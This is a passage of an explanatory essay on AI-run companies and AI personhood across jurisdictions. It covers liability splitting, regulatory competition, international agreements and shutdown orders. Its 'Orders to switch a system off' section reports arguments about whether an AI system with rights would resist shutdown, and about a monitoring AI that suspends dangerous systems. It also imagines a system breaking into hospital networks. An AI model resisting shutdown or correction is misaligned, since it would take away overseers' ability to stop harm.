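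Utah's ban on AI personhood does apply to the AI inside the company. Delaware's draft binds the AI manager to the operating agreement, although only the company and its owner may enforce it. If the owner asked a Utah court to order the AI itself to obey the agreement, the court would have to refuse, because the order would treat the AI as having a legal obligation, which falls within Utah's definition of personhood. The owner could retrain or replace the software instead.

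The contract doesn't depend on the AI being a person either. Utah has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a contract for a company without human review. If the AIC breaks the contract, the steel company can sue it, but perhaps not in Utah. Under the draft, Delaware law governs an AIC's contracts unless they provide otherwise. The draft also treats a business that deals with an AIC after receiving the required warnings as having agreed to sue only in Delaware's Court of Chancery. A Utah judge would have to decide whether that is a real agreement or just Delaware trying to keep cases out of Utah's courts.

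The lorry driver has not agreed to anything, so he can sue in Germany, where he was hurt. Germany would probably recognise the AIC even if its real seat were hard to locate. LoPucki thinks a 1954 treaty between the United States and Germany gives Delaware companies essentially the same rights as EU companies, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has recognised American companies under the treaty since 2003.

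German law governs the accident itself, because the EU's Rome II Regulation generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the mistake happened on a server in Virginia. Delaware's draft would apply Delaware law to an AIC's accidents unless the usual conflict-of-laws principles require otherwise.

The driver may have trouble proving fault. German law often attributes the carelessness of human representatives to their company, but here no human was operating the crane. He would have to argue that the AIC had organised its business carelessly, for instance by using the software without adequate safeguards. Delaware's presumption that an AIC knows whatever its AI can work out might not help him, because German law governs what counts as fault. He could also sue the steel company if it had failed to keep the depot safe, and the crane's maker or the software's developer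 under EU product liability rules if their product was defective.

If the AIC is liable but can't pay, the driver will want to sue its owner. German courts generally apply the law of a company's home jurisdiction to its owner's liability, so Delaware law decides whether the owner has to cover the debt, even though German law decides how much the AIC owes. Delaware's liability shield therefore protects the owner in Hamburg, but the driver can also rely on the owner's duty to top up the AIC's capital. The draft doesn't protect owners from liability for their own conduct either, so the driver could sue the owner separately for carelessly choosing an unsafe system.

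Utah would probably treat an Argentine automated company the same way. In Germany, the company couldn't rely on the American treaty. If its sole owner ran it from Hamburg, a German court could apply the real seat rule and make the owner pay personally. If its real seat was in Buenos Aires, the court would normally recognise the company, but the driver could find it had almost no assets, since the Argentine bill sets no special minimum capital.

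Refusing to recognise the AI-run company at all might not help the driver, because he would lose a defendant unless the court also made someone else liable.

### A hundred thin companies

An owner who can choose where to form a company can also choose how many to form there. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analysed this problem in a November 2026 paper on personhood for AI entities. According to the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Zucca treats personhood as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, and asks when this still leaves people with enough reason to prevent harm.

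AI-run companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many companies that each hold little capital. Suppose an owner needs software to do 100 tasks, each with a 1% chance of causing $10 million in harm. On average, one of the 100 tasks will go wrong, so the expected harm is $10 million.

If one company with $5 million in capital does all 100 tasks, it pays $5 million whenever at least one goes wrong. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the accidents are independent. The company therefore pays about $3.2 million on average, and the victims bear the rest of the losses.

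Now suppose the owner forms 100 companies, gives each one task and divides the same $5 million among them. Each company has $50,000 and a 1% chance of losing it, so the average payout is $500 per company and $50,000 in total. The owner has withdrawn no capital and the expected harm is still $10 million, but the expected bill has fallen by more than 98%.

The owner doesn't need to put every task in its own company. With five tasks in each of 20 companies, the expected payment is still only about $245,000. This fits Zucca's finding that companies with a few units of activity keep most of the benefit of splitting.

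The calculation changes if all the companies use the same AI model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hidden defect makes all 100 tasks go wrong at once, and otherwise nothing happens. The expected harm is still $10 million, but it now comes from a rare billion-dollar disaster:

| How the owner divides the $5 million | Expected payment if accidents are independent | Expected payment if all accidents share one cause |
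|---|---|---|
| One company | $3.2 million | $50,000 |
| 20 companies | $245,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 companies | $50,000 | $50,000 |

A single company does no better than a hundred in the last column, because $5 million is tiny compared with $1 billion. A rule that treated the hundred companies as one would solve the first problem but not the second. The developer is usually the one who could have found the defect, and Zucca argues that current law makes developers pay for only a small fraction of such harm.

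Zucca compares the developer to a bank that sells bundled loans to investors. Regulators make such banks keep at least 5% of the risk so that the banks have a reason to check the loans. Under a 5% rule, the developer in the example would owe about $50 million of the $995 million that the companies couldn't pay. Under Zucca's model, it would have to cover nearly all of the $995 million, or the full harm if nobody can observe how much work it does on safety.

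Capital rules modelled on insurance regulation could also miss the problem. EU insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. A shared defect with a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster in a given year falls below that threshold, so a similar rule might require no extra capital for it and give nobody a reason to prevent it.

Zucca proposes adding up liability across companies under common control, making developers liable for defects in their models and requiring them to hold capital to pay, and judging capital rules by the incentives they create. The first remedy would be easier to escape by moving than the second, because an owner's liability for a company's debts usually depends on the law of the place where the company is registered. If Germany adopted the first remedy as a rule of company law, the owner could register all hundred companies elsewhere. Liability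 for accidents is normally governed by the law of the place where the harm occurs, so Germany could apply the second remedy to a developer in California whose model caused harm in Germany.

Business owners were splitting companies like this long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court said that owning ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, didn't by itself make a man personally liable to a pedestrian whom one of the cabs had hit. AI could make such splitting much cheaper, except where each company needs separate approval and minimum capital, as in Delaware's draft.

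### Who has moved, and who might

Businesses can already choose a jurisdiction's company law without operating there. Delaware has more than twice as many registered businesses as residents, and most of the businesses operate elsewhere. They have reasons other than lax rules for registering there, including specialist judges and a large body of case law, but they also respond when the law changes. Tesla moved its registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. The following year Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling owner.

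American scholars have mostly praised competition between states for company registrations. Roberta Romano called it the "genius of American corporate law" because it makes states responsive to investors. LoPucki thinks companies that can choose their regulators will choose "no meaningful regulation at all", and that some of the resulting harm falls on people outside the company. He warns that rules against AI-controlled companies would fail until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted them.

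His survey of company law shows how easily an existing company can leave. It can sell its assets to a new company abroad, merge with a foreign company or, in some places, convert into one by filing a form. Six of the eight jurisdictions he examined outside the United States allowed at least one of these methods in each direction. The other two, China and Japan, allowed none. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company become a local one while still existing abroad, so it can leave quickly if the other government turns hostile.

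The closest precedent in Europe is founders' use of British companies after *Centros*. Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner studied more than two million British companies and found a large increase in registrations from other EU countries after the Court's rulings. Founders were mainly avoiding minimum capital requirements and high set-up costs. Germany responded in 2008 by creating a type of company that needs only one euro of capital. After Britain left the EU, a Munich court held in 2021 that a British limited company run from Germany could no longer count on German recognition as a limited company.

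Shipowners have gone further, registering more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, according to UN Trade and Development. Most of those ships' owners are based elsewhere. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the country whose flag it flies. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, an international tribunal held that other countries can't refuse to recognise a ship's nationality because the link is weak.

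Delaware and Argentina want similar business from AI companies. When Delaware's legislature approved plans for the AI trial, Senator Stephanie Hansen said the trial would put the state "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. The summary of Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 352* (2026), an unrelated update to the state's LLC law, says the bill aims in part to maintain the law's "national preeminence". In Fortune (2026), the AIC's promoters compared it to earlier company forms that other states first resisted and later copied. The Next Web reports that Argentina's government is offering AI investors the new type of company, low corporate tax and no regulation of AI itself.

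These statements are evidence that governments want to compete for AI businesses, but not that those businesses will move. No one appears to have registered an AI-run company in one jurisdiction to escape a personhood ban in another. Neither new type of company is available yet, and a business that just wants software to make its decisions can use an ordinary LLC. The main reason to move would be a stronger liability shield or freedom from a rule that directors must be human.

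Moving a company's registration also doesn't move its customers or victims, so German accident law would still apply to an accident in Hamburg. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell AI systems in the EU, and in some cases to foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use there. Governments treat foreign ships similarly, inspecting them in port and detaining unsafe ones whatever their flag. This approach works best when the government has something to seize, because a company that sells only software and keeps its money abroad can lose a case in Germany and never pay.

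Banks are another obstacle, because they generally must identify the humans who own or control a company before opening an account. A US rule that took effect in 2018 required banks to identify at least one individual with significant responsibility for managing a corporate customer. An AIC's manager is software, so a bank would probably ask about the owner's representative instead. An AI-run company could pay someone to pose as its controller, but LoPucki notes that investigators say such front men usually confess quickly. It could also avoid banks by accepting only cryptocurrency, but that would exclude many customers.

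Governments can make these checks harder by collecting less information. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a new duty to report their real owners to the federal government. The separate company law bill in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, includes rules for automated companies and for identifying real owners, though it also covers companies that move between jurisdictions.

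The new laws would also require an AIC and an Argentine decentralised organisation to each have a human representative, and an AIC's owner would have to accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts. Either text would therefore be less useful than the publicity suggests to a developer who wants a company with nobody to sue or question.

Developers could also move to avoid a law that protected AI systems for their own sake. They can copy a model to a foreign server much more easily than a farmer can move a herd, so a ban on cruel treatment might only push it abroad. A country could respond by controlling what companies sell there. Since 2013 the EU has banned the sale of cosmetics newly tested on animals, even if the tests took place abroad. To enforce a similar rule for AI, inspectors would have to be able to tell from a finished service how its developer had treated the model.

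## Coordination between states: what has been agreed and what could go wrong

The closest thing to a worldwide agreement on AI personhood is half a sentence in the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. Paragraph 68 asks governments to ensure that a human being or an organisation is always ultimately answerable, and adds that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". Most of the Recommendation concerns other matters. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* highlights its bans on social scoring and mass surveillance.

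The Recommendation is soft law. UNESCO's members have to report on what they have done about it, but no court can make them follow it. The United States wasn't a member when the Recommendation was adopted in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

Argentina's bill complies with the letter of paragraph 68 because it gives legal personality to a company, which is liable for damage, and not to the AI system running it. The bill is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paragraph, under which liability rules should fit the principle of human oversight. An automated company needs no human staff, and Article 14 doesn't name anyone to oversee the software. Delaware's draft provides for a human representative and a way to shut the AI down, but it is harder to reconcile with the wording on legal personality because it counts the AI manager as a "person"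 for some purposes.

UNESCO's first draft also said that responsibility should not be delegated to an AI system. *Legal personality & AI systems*, a forum post, objected that the draft seemed to forbid any legal entity run wholly by software, and suggested that a company is itself an artificial agent. Paragraph 68 no longer contains the words about delegation, which makes Argentina's position easier to defend.

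### A model law and an unfinished treaty

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws for national legislatures to adopt. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) covers contracts that software makes or performs without human review. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on who answers for the software's actions. If they don't, the law attributes each action to the person who uses the system to take that action, even if the result was unexpected.

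Article 8 limits this. If a seller's software offers a €50,000 lathe for €50, the offer counts as the seller's, but the buyer can't rely on it when the seller could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer should have realised that. This is a sensible compromise between Kurki's options of treating the software as a tool or as a representative. Article 10 adds that nobody escapes a legal duty merely because they used an automated system.

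In an AI-run company, however, the "person who uses the system" would be the company itself. The model law therefore applies to a Delaware AIC just as it does to a supermarket, and it doesn't require a human to run either. It also covers only contracts, so it wouldn't help someone injured in an accident.

The model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. According to the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), the Assembly adopted its resolution on the text without a vote and only recommended that states give the text "favourable consideration". Such a recommendation can still be effective, since more than 90 states have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier model law on electronic commerce.

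The only treaty of the three is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention would require states to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it covers public authorities and private actors. Governments have some choice in how they deal with private companies. Norway has said it will apply the convention's own rules to them, while the EU will rely on its AI Act.

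The convention isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By October 2026 only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it, in May of that year. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories by October 2026, including the United States, Japan and Albania but not Argentina.

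Even if the convention enters into force, it would not settle who can be a legal person. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the convention "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI, which include company law.

### The British plan for the G20

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that includes Argentina, the United States, China and the EU. Its central principle would be that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for this "Manchester Compact":

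- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The plan doesn't mention legal status, but a government that took the principle seriously would have trouble accepting one of Bayern's companies, in which no human can overrule the software.

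Britain will host the summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). Its chances of producing a detailed agreement look modest. In September 2026 the G20, under American leadership, agreed to *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that all members backed an approach favouring existing regulators over new ones, but that major differences over safety and oversight remained. The US had earlier rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of AI, according to Deccan Herald.

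Most governments could probably sign a statement about human control of AI, but they would find it harder to agree on what a company must do to prove that a human has control. G20 declarations are political promises, not treaties.

### A race to attract AI companies

Some fear that states will race to offer a new type of company run by AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that a state earns $10 million a year in fees from these companies, and that they cause $30 million in uncompensated harm, 95% of it to people abroad. The state gains $8.5 million after subtracting its own share of the harm, while people elsewhere lose $28.5 million. If every state makes the same calculation, each offers this type of company and is harmed by the companies formed in other states.

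The harm in this example goes uncompensated because the owners are protected and the companies have too little money. An ordinary company with a strong liability shield would produce the same result, even if the software were not called a person. States worried about a race should therefore focus more on capital and insurance than on the word "person".

So far, states are not competing much to offer the loosest rules. Delaware, which has the most to gain from company registrations, has drafted stricter rules for AICs than for its ordinary LLCs. Argentina's government has promised to amend its bill after criticism. Both want banks and customers elsewhere to accept their companies, so they have some reason to keep standards up. That could change if another country offered the same limited liability without Delaware's capital rules and attracted a lot of business.

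### Orders to switch a system off

Several critics of AI rights, including Yuval Noah Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Yoshua Bengio, worry that nobody could lawfully switch off a dangerous system that had rights. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that US law would allow the shutdown, even if the system had the same kind of personhood as a human. They don't think any current system qualifies for that status.

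Their argument depends on the difference between suspending and deleting a system. They assume that an AI person would have a right to continued existence. Deletion would end that existence, but suspension would not if the system's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and current state were saved, because the same system could start again later. Suspension would restrict only the system's liberty, and governments already restrict human liberty for public safety through quarantine and involuntary psychiatric commitment.

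Such restrictions require a fair procedure. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that courts deciding how much procedure is due should weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interests.

Alexander and Simon imagine a specialised AI without personhood that watches for signs of danger and can suspend a system immediately. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and an agent chosen in advance could speak for the suspended system. The government would have to keep justifying the suspension at regular reviews, since an endless suspension amounts to deletion. It might also have to fund efforts to make the system safe.

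They add that this could make a system less likely to resist. A system that expects deletion has more to lose by cooperating than one that expects a pause and a hearing. This works only if the system believes the promise, so a government that breaks it once might find the next system harder to stop.

The distinction is a good answer to the claim that rights and an off-switch are incompatible, but Alexander and Simon understate the harm of a long suspension. They compare it to dreamless sleep and write that the system doesn't surrender future opportunities. But a system that restarts after ten years has missed ten years of work and relationships with people. The scheme also needs a monitoring AI that can recognise danger early without suspending harmless systems, and nobody has shown how to build one reliable enough.

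#### Two courts and one system

The argument becomes more complicated when two countries are involved. Suppose, for illustration, that Chile recognises some AI systems as persons and Canada doesn't. A developer in Toronto runs one of these systems on servers in both countries. Canada discovers that the system has been breaking into hospital networks and orders the developer to delete it everywhere. Canadian police can enter the data centre in Canada but not the one in Chile. The developer could delete the copy in Chile by sending a command from Toronto, but Chilean law forbids deleting a person.

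Technology companies have faced a similar problem over data. In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that a US warrant didn't cover them. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, under which warrants cover data that American providers hold abroad. The Act also lets providers object in some cases if obeying would break the law of a country that has made an agreement with the United States.

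Alexander and Simon's distinction makes the Canadian case easier to solve. If Canada asked only for a suspension, Chile could treat the order as a foreign quarantine and enforce it while still recognizing the system's right to exist. The two countries could agree in advance to enforce each other's temporary orders, with a saved copy of the system and a prompt hearing. EU countries already do something like this when they freeze a suspect's assets at another member state's request.

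They would still have to decide which court holds the hearing. If a Chilean judge orders a restart and a Canadian judge orders the system to stay off, a restart in Chile could put Canadian hospitals at risk again. A higher court could resolve such a conflict within the United States, but Chile and Canada would have to create a court to do so or agree whose decision prevails.

Citizenship could create another problem. Alexander and Simon point out in a footnote that governments may deport non-citizens instead of detaining them. Deporting a dangerous AI system would be an especially bad idea, because it could keep causing harm over the internet from abroad.

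#### Property and companies

A dispute over property is more likely in the near future, because it doesn't require any country to recognise an AI system as a person. Many investment treaties let a foreign company claim compensation if a government takes its property. Argentina, which has faced more of these claims than almost any other country, has such a treaty with the United States. If Argentina ordered a Delaware company to shut down its AI system, the company could bring a claim. It might well lose, because tribunals usually accept genuine safety measures that don't discriminate against foreigners. But the prospect of an expensive case could make a government hesitate when it needs to act quickly.

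A state can dissolve an AI-run company it created, so Alexander and Simon think such companies pose no off-switch problem. Dissolution ends the company's rights but doesn't stop its software, and the same model could be running another company the next day. Germany also couldn't dissolve a company that Delaware had created. It could only restrict what the company did in Germany. Delaware's requirement that applicants be able to shut down the AI agent itself is more useful, and other countries would benefit from a way to request a shutdown.

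### Welfare rules and foreign servers

If some AI systems did have moral status, a country that protected them might only push them abroad. Two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman explain why this could matter more for digital minds than for animals. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) points out that digital minds could multiply quickly and run much faster than human brains. Some, which the paper calls "super-beneficiaries", might also get far more well-being than a human from the same resources.

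A single permissive country would matter because digital minds could be copied and run at high speed. Suppose a data centre there runs 10,000 copies of a mind, each 100 times as fast as a human brain. Together they would have a million years of experience in one year. If that experience were bad, protective laws in every other country would not prevent this very large harm.

Farming offers some evidence that production moves when welfare rules differ. In 1999, Britain banned sow stalls, narrow cages in which pregnant pigs can't turn around. Its pig herd shrank over the following years, and imports from countries that still allowed the stalls helped fill the gap. Disease and a strong pound also hurt British farmers, so the ban wasn't the only cause. The EU restricted the stalls from 2013, which reduced the advantage of producing pork elsewhere in Europe.

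The risk that developers will move abroad to avoid a rule depends on how much the rule burdens them. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) recommends storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later. Anthropic has already promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, according to Alexander and Simon. Hardly any developer would move abroad to avoid the cost of storage. A rule that made training much slower would give developers more reason to move, but no one yet knows whether it would prevent any suffering.

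This makes welfare the least urgent of these problems, though possibly the largest in the long run. Governments can't usefully agree on how to treat AI systems until there is better evidence about which systems, if any, can suffer and what harms them.

### Finding a system that runs everywhere

A developer can run copies of one model in a dozen countries at once and send each request to whichever data centre has room, so a user in Manchester may not know which country an answer came from. Switching the model off in eleven of those countries may accomplish little, since users everywhere can connect to the copies in the twelfth.

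The legal difficulty is deciding what counts as one AI person. If all the copies together are one person, suspending those in Canada doesn't interrupt its existence while the copies in Chile keep running. If each copy is a person, a government that suspends 10,000 of them may have to hold 10,000 hearings. Alexander and Simon describe language models as having one unchanging architecture with billions of short-lived, overlapping instances. They doubt that the characters these instances play have the lasting identity that personhood requires.

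They think identity would be easier to establish for some robots, such as one that can't be backed up and whose own hardware holds its long-term memory and does all its thinking. Such a robot would also be easy to find. On their criteria, then, the systems with the best claim to personhood may also be the easiest to locate. Welfare rules would still face problems of location, because a short-lived instance might be able to suffer even if it isn't a lasting person.

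For most purposes, governments would do better to look for whoever controls a model's weights. A developer has an address and managers who can receive an order, wherever its servers are. This approach fails once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and no single company can switch it off.

### What states could agree on

The main options would deal with different parts of the problem:

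| Remedy | Race for AI companies | Conflict over shutdown | Avoiding welfare rules | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ban on AI personhood | Little effect, since AI can still run companies | Removes claims based on an AI's rights, but not on property | No help, and could block protection | Nearly every state |
| Recognition with minimum conditions | Strong where companies need access to a market | Can require a working off-switch and a saved copy | Could include rules on treatment later | A few large markets |
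| Shared register | Shows who controls a company and which model it uses | Shows whom to contact | Shows who is responsible, but not how they treat the system | Most states that register companies |
| Liability for humans and companies | Strong if victims can collect | Little effect | No help | Each state alone, with help in collecting |

A common ban would be easier to check than a ban on dangerous laboratories, because a country couldn't hide a legal status that it expected courts and banks to respect. But a ban in the style of paragraph 68 wouldn't affect Argentina's companies, and a wider one would need a definition of "AI-run" that excluded ordinary companies using trading software. If some AI systems later turned out to matter for their own sake, every country would also have to change its law at once or break the treaty.

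Minimum conditions seem more promising, and they can work without every country's consent, as they do in shipping. Under the international convention on liability for oil pollution, large tankers must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly against the insurer. Countries that have joined must demand proof of insurance from any such tanker that uses their ports, even one registered in a country that hasn't joined. A shipowner who registers in the most lenient country therefore still needs insurance to deliver oil to those ports.

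AI-run companies could face similar conditions, such as insurance, a named human who can stop the software, and a promise to obey temporary suspension orders. A company selling only software doesn't enter a port, but it usually needs payment services, cloud computing or an app store. Governments could require providers of these services to check for insurance, much as China requires app stores to check that companion apps have had safety assessments. Delaware's draft would fit such a system fairly easily, because it lets the sandbox committee make agreements with foreign regulators. Argentina's companies would have to buy insurance that their own law doesn't require.

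A shared register of AI-run companies could be a modest first step. The G20 has supported a shared register before. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which firms were exposed to it, so they created a worldwide system of 20-character codes that identify the parties to financial trades. The EU later made the code a condition of many trades, which gave firms a strong reason to get one. An entry for an AI-run company could name its owner, its model and the person able to shut it down. Regulators could then see whether a hundred small companies relied on the same model. They would still need a separate rule to make anyone pay for harm those companies caused.

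The last option is to ignore the AI system's status and make humans or companies liable for what it does. UNCITRAL's model law takes this approach to contracts, and Germany could apply it to accidents without the agreement of Delaware or Argentina. The approach is weakest when victims have to collect the money abroad. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention helps them enforce a judgment in another member country, but one of its main rules for injuries requires that the act directly causing the harm happened in the country whose court gave the judgment. If software on a server in Virginia causes a beam to fall in Hamburg, the company could argue that the act happened in Virginia. States could fix this by agreeing that an AI system acts where its output takes effect, a much narrower agreement than one on what an AI system is.

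That rule, together with compulsory insurance, would probably help victims more than a treaty on personhood. But the rule and the insurance would not help an AI system that was itself the victim. States that took that possibility seriously could place duties on developers, as animal law does on owners, without first agreeing to call the system a person.

### The case for letting states differ

Alexander and colleagues warn that countries' different answers to questions about AI may produce conflicts of law and make a global consensus harder to reach. They mention people who want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance. Such conflicts are awkward, but courts can often manage them. If one country let a robot inherit and its owner left it a house in Utah, a Utah court would normally apply Utah law to the house, under which the robot couldn't inherit it. Countries have long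 disagreed about who can marry or inherit, and they haven't needed a worldwide rule.

Disagreement can also be useful. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". In the DABUS cases, for example, Australia accepted a machine as an inventor for nine months, and other countries could read the arguments on both sides without changing their own patent law. If every patent office had adopted Justice Beach's rule by treaty, reversing it would have taken much longer than one appeal.

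A Delaware trial in which companies hold enough capital and deal only with businesses that know about the experiment comes reasonably close to meeting Brandeis's condition about risk, though an accident could still hurt a bystander. A hundred poorly funded companies selling worldwide would not meet it. The condition is also a reason to treat experiments with company law differently from experiments with rights that would be wrong to take back. A legislature can abolish a type of company that fails, but it can't simply end a trial in which it has recognised AI systems as persons because they matter for their own sake.

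Other countries can learn from Delaware only if they see the results, but the state would keep most of its companies' records from the public, and its final report may not appear before late 2029 or 2030. The G20 leaders meeting in Manchester in November 2027 will have to negotiate without that report.
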